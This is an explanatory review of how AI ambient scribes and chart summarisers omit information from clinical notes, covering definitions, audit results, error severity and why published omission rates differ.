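# Omitted information in AI-generated summaries that decision-makers rely on

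## What counts as an omission in a summary?

Language models now write many of the summaries that doctors, caseworkers and managers read before they act. The source may be a conversation, a medical record, a document or a stream of messages. An omission is information in the source that the reader needed but the summary leaves out. A commission error is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. If the statement is invented, researchers usually call it a hallucination.

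Much of the research on omissions comes from medicine, where two kinds of product have spread quickly. Ambient scribes are software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Chart summarisers condense a patient's existing record, typically before a visit. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of the 1,342 US physicians who responded in January and February 2026 used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024, and 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21%. Doximity, an online network for US clinicians, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed were using ambient scribes or similar voice tools by January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring, though it surveys its own members and does not claim that they represent the profession.

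Counting hospitals instead of doctors gives a higher figure. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals using record software from Epic, a large supplier, had adopted an ambient scribe. Rollins School of Public Health's *Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted Ambient AI* gives the exact share as 62% of 2,784 hospitals by 2025. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found that scribes had reached nearly every eligible physician in one large academic health network. Epic reported in February 2026 that clinicians were using its built-in chart-summary feature more than 16 million times a month, almost three times the level of the previous November. This is the company's own count of uses, and it doesn't measure how often clinicians acted on a summary without looking further.

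### From source to summary

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review written for dentists, describes how an ambient scribe works. A microphone captures the conversation, and speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript with a label for each speaker. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then generates a draft note from the transcript, sometimes also using material from the patient's record. The clinician reviews, corrects and files the draft. A chart summariser works from existing notes instead of audio.

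NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask whether a product's summaries are extractive (taken directly from the transcript) or abstractive (combining information into new text). A model generates an abstractive summary word by word, and this process does not produce a list of the omitted facts.

Some information is lost before the language model starts writing. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often mangles or drops short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's yes or no. A note can then match its transcript perfectly and still lack an answer the patient gave. Whether a study counts this as an omission depends on whether it compares the note with the conversation or with the transcript.

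A language model can itself omit information when it writes a summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. In one consultation, the clinician explains that the illness looks like gastroenteritis and then gives advice. One scribe's note contains the advice but no diagnosis. Every line of the note may be accurate, but a doctor who reads it later will find a plan without the reason for it.

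### Salience and coverage

A summary is supposed to leave things out, so missing information is not a fault in itself. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise five kinds of medical text and measured how much it compressed them. The compression ratio ranged from 1.6:1 for radiology findings to 12.9:1 for research articles, with consultations at 1.8:1 and one hospital system's discharge summaries at 10:1.

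Clinicians also normally leave most sentences in a hospital record out of their summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the accounts of each stay that clinicians had written for the discharge summaries. It found that 5.9% of the sentences appeared directly in the account, 30.5% supported something in the account without being stated there, and 63.5% had no bearing on it. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the sentences, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians.

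The reader's purpose determines whether leaving something out of a summary is an omission or ordinary condensing. In *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a test for omissions, which is to identify the content a text needs to achieve its communicative goal and check that it is there. Leaving out unimportant material does not count as an omission, and including it may make the text less useful. Reiter gives the example of a patient who tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time. A summary without that remark could lead to a misdiagnosis.

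Researchers split the test into two judgements. Salience is how much a fact in the source matters for the summary's purpose. Coverage is whether that fact appears in the summary. Bedi and colleagues, who call salience "importance", give every source sentence $u_j$ a yes-or-no label for each, and define the omissions in a document as the set

$$O = \{\,u_j : \text{importance}(u_j) = 1 \ \text{and}\ \text{coverage}(u_j) = 0\,\}$$

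In words: the sentences that belong in a good summary and have no counterpart in the actual one, not even a paraphrase.

Lin and colleagues use finer scales. They define the salience of a sentence as the probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary, given the whole record. Coverage is 0 if the content is absent from the summary, 1 if it is indirectly reflected and 2 if it is directly stated. Their software ranks the sentences of a record by salience, keeps the top 100, and reports those with a coverage of 0 as candidate omissions.

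The cut-off at 0 can leave useful omitted details unreported, as one of the paper's examples shows. A sentence in the record describes a patient with chronic bronchiectasis, a lung disease, and three days of worsening breathlessness. The summary gives a flare of bronchiectasis as the most likely cause of the symptoms but leaves out the three days. The record's sentence scores 1, so the method would not report it, even though a reader who needed to know how long the patient had been breathless could not find out from the summary.

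Salience is the harder judgement of the two, partly because someone has to decide whose purpose counts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) asked physicians whether a draft lacked information they would have included if they had written the note themselves. Lin and colleagues trained their model on what clinicians had included in the past. Both approaches use what clinicians choose to include as a proxy for what readers need. This is practical because clinicians leave a record of their choices, but a pharmacist, a covering doctor and a benefits assessor may each want different information from the same note.

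Judges also don't agree by default on which details matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details. Without written criteria, the models reached a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, but that test used a different pair of models and a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Uncertainty about which details matter also makes a count of omissions uncertain.

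### Omission against commission

A commission error leaves text in the summary that can be checked against the source. In the census of three scribes, one note replaced Cetraben, a skin cream the clinician had prescribed, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Anyone with the transcript can look for "cetirizine" and find no support for it. The missing gastroenteritis diagnosis left no word in the note to look up, so a checker has to start from the source, decide what the note should contain, and then look for it.

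Allergy records show how similar an omission and a commission error can be. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* classed a scribe's entry of "nil known" for a patient allergic to prawns as a commission error. Fox and colleagues found a note with no allergy status, although the clinician had asked and the patient had answered, and classed this as an omission. In both cases the reader lacks the patient's answer, but a doctor may think to ask about a blank and has no reason to question "nil known".

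The terminology is also unsettled. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, includes "information omission" as one of its types, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests summaries of financial texts, counts dropped hedging as hallucination. Automation researchers use "omission error" to mean an operator's failure to act because a machine gave no cue, rather than a fault in a text.

Researchers have focused mostly on errors of commission, such as hallucination. Reiter searched an early 2024 copy of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, and found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission. His searches of two large 2025 conferences were more lopsided, with 96 papers on hallucination and none on omission at ACL, and 64 and one at EMNLP. These were quick keyword searches. They would miss papers that use terms like "completeness"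 or "coverage", and some papers on hallucination may count omissions as hallucinations, as *HAD* does. The true imbalance is probably smaller than 96 to none, but many papers would have to be mislabelled to reverse it.

### Facts that survive in part

A summary can also omit only part of a fact. To test automatic checkers, Fox and colleagues took accurate clinical notes and deleted one known fact from each. Of the 293 deletions they used for testing, 150 left no trace of the fact, while 86 left either part of the original statement or the passage next to it. The gastroenteritis note is similar, since it includes the advice but omits the diagnosis that led to it.

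In the other 57 deletions, the fact still appeared in full elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. One note lost an abnormal finding from its examination section, but the clinician's impression further down still mentioned it. Whether that counts as an omission depends on how people read the note, because someone who reads only the examination section will believe the examination was normal. This situation is common, since about a third of the facts in the undamaged notes (574 of 1,791) appeared in more than one place.

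Other facts appear in the summary without a qualifier that changes their meaning. The qualifier may be part of a dose. In the census, a clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note read "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose. The qualifier may also be a condition. Taylor and colleagues list an instruction to continue a medicine only under certain circumstances that became "take for one month". Summaries can also omit a retraction. One clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint for the thumb, then immediately withdrew it in favour of a wrist brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied". Summaries can also omit that something is only planned, as when a note recorded a heart tracing as done that day although the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

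Summaries also omit uncertainty, including summaries written by people. Fox and colleagues audited notes that clinicians had written for a public research collection and found that "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

These losses fit both definitions. An important word is missing, and without it the sentence makes a claim the source does not support. Such losses are classified inconsistently. When Fox and colleagues clustered their findings automatically, the halved dose fell into a group labelled as omissions and the heart tracing into one labelled as wrong output, while the splint matched no published category.

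### Where the reader stands

How much an omission matters also depends on what else the reader has, and there are broadly three positions.

Some readers of a summary were present at the original event. With ambient scribes, these include the doctor who signs off on the note and often the patient. KFF Health News describes a doctor in Pennsylvania who showed a patient the AI summary at the end of a 30-minute visit; the patient could read it again at home through an online portal. Both could compare the text with what they remembered. But memory fades. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reviewed their notes a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that a physician may reopen their own note much later, no longer remember the conversation, and act on whatever the note contains.

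Other readers missed the event but can open the source. Users of chart summarisers can generally do this because the record is in the same system as the summary. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero*, an assistant that was still in testing in January 2026, links its answers to the documents behind them. A manager with an AI digest of a message channel can usually scroll back through the original messages. But readers who can open the source may not read it all, since the admissions that Lin and colleagues studied averaged about 580 sentences of notes each. Links are also attached to statements in the summary, so a fact that the summary omits has no link.

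The remaining readers have only the summary. Specialists who receive a referral letter are often in this position, as are caseworkers who take over a file with a summary of someone else's interview. Ambient scribes put later readers in this position by design. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells organisations that once a professional has signed off a summary as accurate and adequate, they could delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary, unless they need the originals to monitor the tool. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports firmer guidance from that spring, under which organisations should typically delete both. After deletion, people can check the note against what was said only from memory.

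## What do ambient scribes leave out of clinical notes?

Researchers who sort the errors in scribe notes by type usually find that omissions are the most common. Some compare the note with a script or a checked transcript, and others rely on the physician's memory of the visit.

### Tests against a known conversation

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts that a senior physician had edited from transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits. Two medical residents each played the doctor in every script, once with each product, while a researcher played the patient. This produced 44 draft notes. The residents then searched the drafts for errors, and two reviewers classified the errors.

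The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, spread over 31 drafts, and 88 of the errors were omissions. One draft, for example, described an ear examination without saying which ear. The two products made similar numbers of errors (66 and 61), but omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. The second product's drafts had more text that was correct but irrelevant or out of place (15 instances against 4). This is consistent with a scribe avoiding some omissions by writing down more of everything, but two products and 11 scripts are too few to establish it. The physician had edited the scripts for clarity, which made them tidier than real speech, so both products may do worse in a real clinic.

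In a British audit, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) recorded actors playing eight consultations, averaging about seven minutes each, and gave the same audio to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. They compared each summary with a transcript that a person had checked. Omissions made up 83.8% of errors. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six depending on the product, so a practice's choice of scribe could matter a good deal.

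The number of errors also varied with the type of consultation. Across the seven products, the median was zero for a headache and five for a rash. The clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan for the headache, whereas the rash had no settled diagnosis and needed further tests, which Draper and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for the difference. If they are right, scribes lose the most detail when the diagnosis is unsettled, which is probably when the next clinician needs it most.

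Each product also wrote summaries of roughly the same length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven. The audit found no significant link between a summary's length and the number of errors in it.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) reports errors as a share of sentences instead of a count per note. The researchers work for Tortus AI, a London company that makes a scribe, and were testing their own system. The notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinations. The two percentages have different denominators, so their ratio doesn't mean much. The omission rate may also understate how much relevant information was left out, because the transcripts include sentences that a note doesn't need.

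### How serious the omissions are

Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal) and averaged the ratings. Only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies (details that contradicted the recording). But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the errors in that range.

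Any one omission is less likely to be serious than any one invention, but doctors should still expect most of the serious errors to be omissions.

Those ratings come from staged consultations, in which someone went through the transcript looking for gaps in the notes. Physicians who checked draft notes from their own visits reported something slightly different.

### Physicians checking their own drafts

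Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Its 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They did this from memory, without a transcript, usually later on the day of the visit.

They reported an omission in 64 drafts (18%), a hallucination in 41 (11.5%) and an "accidental inclusion" in 33 (9.3%). An accidental inclusion is something people said in the visit that the scribe recorded by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. Of the 64 omissions, 45 got a 1 or a 2. A missed discussion of a dietary supplement got a 1, while a missed conversation about home safety and assisted living got a 3.

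The physician rated the omission in seven drafts at 4 or 5, meaning a potentially serious or imminent risk. One of these drafts left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

Seven drafts is only 2% of the sample, but at that rate a large health system would still produce many notes with serious omissions. Nine drafts had a hallucination rated as serious, so omissions do not dominate the serious errors here as they did in Draper and colleagues' audit. The method may partly explain this, since a physician who has forgotten that the patient mentioned fatigue will not report that the draft left it out. Biro and colleagues point out that a clinician can recognise a false statement by reading it, but has to remember the visit to notice an omission, which gets harder after seeing several more patients.

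Asking what the physician would have included can overstate omissions, because the answers can reflect personal habits as well as real gaps, though habit probably inflates the mild ratings more than the serious ones.

 The physicians were volunteers and early adopters, and most of them assessed fewer drafts than the project team had asked for.

The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the pilot's notes. The median physician edit changed 9.0% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes went into the record unedited. Editing varied widely, with one physician changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. The data don't show that physicians left errors in the unedited notes, which may have been complete as drafted. Taylor and colleagues do not match the edits to the errors that physicians reported, and a word count doesn't distinguish restoring a missing symptom from changing the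 style.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, of whom 141 were using a scribe. Among the users, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% described the errors they saw as significant to critical. The situations they named as most error-prone were consultations with several patients or carers in the room (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language wasn't English (31%). The survey did not separate omissions from other errors, though one GP commented that scribes "miss important bits".

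### Which details go missing

Draper and colleagues found that scribes most often omitted normal findings, symptoms the patient had reported, and psychosocial context, such as stress at work or a patient's fear that forgetfulness is the start of dementia. These gaps appeared in more than half of the seven products, and the doctors rated some of them as serious.

If an ambient scribe leaves out normal findings, a later reader cannot tell whether the doctor examined, for example, the abdomen and found nothing wrong, or never examined it.

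A Canadian study found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four simulated visits to six scribes and compared the resulting notes with a verbatim transcript, case notes and physicians' notes. All six scribes omitted something, most often from the history of the present illness, the social history or the patient's lifestyle. Some also lost precision. One note recorded a Colles fracture, a type of wrist fracture, as a "fracture", and another recorded it as a "dog fracture".

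Ha and colleagues recorded the kinds of error each product made but did not count the errors, and most of the six products used older language-processing methods rather than large language models. Deciding what counts as an omission took much judgement. For example, three scribes left out dietary information relevant to the visit, but the team still rated them well because the patient's chart might already contain it. The team judged more harshly a scribe that repeatedly omitted new social history directly relevant to the illness, which no earlier note could have contained.

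Missing mental health details were the clearest omission found in a public audit from May 2026. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 scribe vendors. The agency sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. Seventeen of the 20 scribes left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six left them out in both. The audit's summary graphic shows only those six under "incomplete information", so it understates how many scribes omitted these details.

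Other errors were also common. Notes from 12 scribes named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine scribes made up information or suggested additions to the treatment plan.

Two recordings are too few to rank the products, but a gap shared by 17 of 20 is unlikely to be peculiar to one vendor. The test may even have made the products look better than they are. Vendors generated the notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them, but the auditors note that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times.

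Patients have also found gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes cases from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, that the Guardian reported in August. In one, a consultant had told a patient to get a migraine drug prescribed again, but the summary did not mention it. Another patient received a diagnosis of demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, after the scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". As with the withdrawn thumb splint in Fox and colleagues' census of three scribes, a small omission produced a false statement. Cases like these can't show how often such omissions happen.

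### What nobody says aloud

An ambient scribe works from sound, so its notes omit anything a clinician sees or feels during an examination unless someone describes it aloud. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics (*AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds*, 2026) that doctors have to narrate the examination, which he called "a little weird" for anyone new to it. Some of his colleagues have declined to use a scribe partly for this reason.

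Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh (2026) reviewed 27 articles on ambient scribes and concluded that the tools miss gestures, facial expressions and movement. Transcripts also leave out silence, which can be a sign of hesitation or discomfort. The review found that notes tend to lose some of what patients do say, including their values, their worries and their own account of the illness, as well as the small talk at the start of a visit, which can tell a clinician a lot. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, makes much the same point about body language and hesitation in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*.

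The evidence on gestures is weaker than the evidence on spoken details. Only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical, and the Edinburgh team acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. An audit that compares a note with a transcript can't fill this gap because gestures are missing from both, so someone who was in the room would have to report them.

Patients may also withhold information because a scribe is listening. Healthwatch commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). In the poll, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, but only 29% when discussing sexual health, 28% mental health and 23% domestic abuse. One patient, who found out about the scribe only afterwards, wrote that they would have told the GP less if they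 had known.

A fact that a patient withholds is not an omission in the sense used here, because it never entered the conversation, but the next reader of the note still lacks it. The poll measured how comfortable people expect to feel, so it doesn't show how many have actually withheld something.

### Comparison with notes written by people

Clinicians also forget and abbreviate, so a count of what AI scribes omit does not by itself show that the scribes do worse. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared the two by giving audio of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came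 from software, scored the notes on a 50-point scale covering ten aspects of quality.

The human notes scored higher than the scribes' notes for all five visits. The scribes did especially badly on organisation, usefulness and thoroughness, the aspect closest to omission. For a visit about acute low back pain, The Hospitalist reports scores of 43.8 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes.

Some of that very large gap may come from the recordings. NEJM Clinician notes that speakers had accents in two of the five recordings, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. Real clinics have all of these conditions, but they test speech recognition as much as summarising. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that their clinicians did not write under real-world constraints. The study therefore compares scribes with clinicians whose only task was the note, and a GP with a full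 waiting room may write a much less detailed one.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with Draper and colleagues' audit, in which five of seven scribes had median scores of 45.5 or more on a closely related 50-point scale. A doctor scored those summaries without human notes for comparison, which may have raised their scores.

A general quality score is a poor guide to omissions. Draper and colleagues found that their score correlated only weakly with the severity of a summary's errors. Ha and colleagues rated the notes of three of the six scribes as excellent, although all six had omitted something.

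In the GP survey, 55% of users rated the scribe's notes as better than standard documentation. These users were early adopters, and Blease and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for the technology may have influenced their answers. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. But Healthwatch concluded that it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes, and that seems right on the present evidence.

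### What clinicians gain, and what buyers measure

The main argument for scribes is that they save clinicians time and attention. In the GP survey, 80% of users spent less time on documentation and 70% reported a lower mental load during consultations. An NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters reported 23.5% more direct interaction with patients and 8.2% shorter appointments. Hassey and Gooch (2026) criticise scribes in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, and Gooch, a GP, has stopped using one, but they cite these figures without disputing them.

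Reported time savings are smaller in the United States. Medical Economics describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, in which those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Their time in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Wachter thinks scribes don't save much time and that their main value is making the work more enjoyable and keeping doctors in their jobs. About 70% of UCSF physicians use one, and about 90% of those say they love it.

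MedPage Today's *Ambient Dictation Works and Reduces Burnout* (2025) reports surveys at two academic centres. Burnout fell by 21.2 percentage points among clinicians who used the technology, though response rates were low.

These gains could plausibly also make notes better. A doctor who isn't typing may listen more closely and ask about things that would otherwise not come up. On the other hand, Wachter says that typing a note used to remind him, mid-sentence, of a question he had not asked. An audit that starts from a finished recording would not detect either effect.

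Time saved is much easier to measure than missing information. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* found that the public material from a major UK trial of scribes had no structured breakdown of error types or their clinical risk. It adds that most scribes appear to keep no record of the errors doctors correct, such as when a doctor adds a missing symptom to a draft. A record of these corrections could show vendors and hospitals what a scribe tends to omit.

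Ontario tested the notes for accuracy before it approved its vendors, but the results had little influence on which ones it approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in the province was worth 30%. The 20 approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. There was no minimum accuracy score, so a vendor could have scored zero and still been approved.

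The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors received guidance on reviewing the AI-generated notes but were not required to confirm in the software that they had done so. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, responded that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026).

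## Why do published omission rates disagree?

Three published figures for omissions could all describe the same notes, because each uses a different denominator. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues found that notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues reported an omission in 18% of their drafts. In the British audit by Draper and colleagues, omissions made up 83.8% of errors.

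### One set of notes, three rates

This example uses four hypothetical notes, each from a consultation with a 50-sentence transcript. Each omission is one transcript sentence that the note should have covered but didn't.

| Note | Transcript sentences | Omissions | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 6 | 3 |

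The notes omit 6 of 200 transcript sentences (3%). Two of the four notes (50%) have at least one omission, and 6 of the 9 errors (67%) are omissions.

The per-sentence rate measures how much of the conversation is missing from the notes, so it falls if the doctor and patient make more small talk. The per-note rate shows how often a draft will need something added, but it counts note A, with five omissions, the same as note B, with one. The share of errors measures only the mix of error types. If the vendor fixed all three commission errors, omissions would rise from 67% to 100% of errors, even though the notes would leave out as much as before.

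The data from Asgari and colleagues also give different figures depending on how omissions are counted. Their doctors marked 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones across 450 notes. The published omission rate is 3.45%, but the same data give 3.8 omissions per note. Omissions make up 90% of all errors and 77% of those that could change the diagnosis or treatment. The 3.45% is an average over 18 versions of the system, with 25 notes from each. One version omitted 84 sentences, while another, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, omitted 235.

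Hallucination rates have the same problem. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The 1.47% figure matches the share of note sentences that Asgari and colleagues found to be hallucinated. Dividing by the number of sentences makes almost any rate look small.

### The census of three scribes

Studies that use the same denominator disagree too. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors in their August 2026 census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. They argue that differences in counting could produce such a spread, and they tested part of that argument on their own data.

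The census covered 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were mock UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. In 30 of those scenarios, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Fox and colleagues call the three scribes A, B and C. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, each from a different template, which brought the total to 565 notes.

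Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 then went through every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an omission, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed those 5,898 against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible. A third model decided when the two disagreed. After this review, 618 findings remained, about one in ten of those checked.

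At least one of these findings appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The rate was 21.3% for scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because A received transcripts while the other two received audio. The number of findings overstates the number of mistakes, since several passes could report the same mistake. After a language model grouped the duplicates, roughly 265 distinct errors remained.

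The mix of consultations affects the result, and no clinic has this mix. Findings appeared in 43.4% of notes on the mock UK consultations, compared with 13.5% of notes on the ten scenarios whose author knew nothing of the planted details. The scribes also had no patient record, and they sometimes invented a name or a sex that a record would have supplied. Excluding these findings and the invented calendar dates lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

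Omissions account for 143 of the 618 findings. The largest group in the census, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medication lists, and includes invented and altered entries as well as omissions. Among them is the note that recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer about allergies. Another 53 findings are diagnoses that the clinician told the patient but the note left out, such as the missing gastroenteritis. All 53 came from scribe A, across both of its templates, so they probably reflect how that product lays out its notes. Another 16 findings concern time off work. One clinician advised a patient, a nurse, to stay at home, but the plan didn't mention it.

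Omissions appeared in 15.4% of the notes, close to the 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. The similarity may be a coincidence, because one figure comes from doctors' memories of their own visits and the other from models instructed to reject anything arguable.

### Changing only the instruction

To measure the effect of the strict instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors. They kept the evidence and settings the same but told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model upheld 79.0% of the candidates under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the strict one.

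The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A vendor could therefore honestly report that about a quarter of the notes are faulty, while a critic could honestly report that nearly all of the same notes are. The choice of model also mattered, though less. GPT-5.5, used alone with the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes.

Two vendor studies cited by Fox and colleagues found similar shifts. In one, the flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%.

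The experiment explains much of the variation in overall error rates, but much less of the gap between 23.1% and the earlier audits' 54% to 86%. In this sample, omissions were 23.9% of the errors that survived the original review and 28.2% of those that survived the lenient one. Even if the reviewers had upheld every candidate, the share would have been only 31.1%.

Most of the gap must come from somewhere else. Likely causes are differences in the products studied and in how the studies searched for errors. Only one of the census's eleven targeted passes looked for omissions. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) reports the highest share in the comparison, 86.3%. It scored each note against a list of the elements the note should contain, a method that will mostly find omissions. Duplicate findings may lower the census's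 share further, since its 42 findings of invented physical examinations come from about 13 errors, whereas its 53 findings of missing diagnoses come from about 32.

In the strict review, the models also upheld only 6.1% of the omissions that the targeted pass proposed, compared with 32.2% of the wrong doses and measurements. Omissions are easier to dismiss than plain factual errors like a wrong dose, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that the note didn't need the missing fact.

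Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 re-read 40 of the rejected omissions to find out why they had been rejected. In 17 cases the fact was not important enough, in 9 that kind of note didn't require it, and in 10 it appeared elsewhere in the note. Some annotation schemes would count those 10 as omissions because they require a fact to be in the right section. Studies can therefore report different omission rates for the same notes, depending on whether they apply this rule.

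### Two clinicians check the findings

A physician who co-wrote the census reviewed 30 items without knowing their status and judged 20 of the 21 surviving findings among them genuine. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study then reviewed 16 different items and judged all 12 surviving findings genuine. This is decent evidence that few of the 618 surviving findings are wrong, although the two clinicians checked only 33 of them.

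The remaining items were 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine too. The strict review may have been throwing out real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown an error and asked if it is real. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. They also didn't measure how many errors all twelve passes missed.

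Adding more clinicians might not settle the matter. In another study that the census cites, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI output. A finding that error rates mean little without a published method suits that business. But they didn't use any of the company's products in the measurements, and they released their prompts, the models' verdicts and all 618 findings. They withheld the scribes' names and notes, so other researchers can rerun the method but can't check the results for each product.

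### The PDQI-9 quality score

Many studies score the whole note, usually with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), instead of counting errors. A rater gives the note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities, such as accuracy, organisation and thoroughness. Only thoroughness directly measures omissions, so a note with a dangerous gap and no other fault might lose at most 4 of 45 points.

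Researchers also change the scale from study to study. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan used all nine items, and one member of their team did the scoring. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* dropped an item and redefined another. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, by Brunner and colleagues, used ten items, including freedom from hallucination and from bias, for a maximum score of 50. The same total score could therefore reflect different levels of quality in different studies.

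Evidence on whether raters agree is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which 220 emergency department notes each received two ratings. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested their own company's AI scribe on 97 visits and found high agreement on every criterion in three of five specialties. In the other two, paediatrics and cardiology, agreement was moderate on some criteria.

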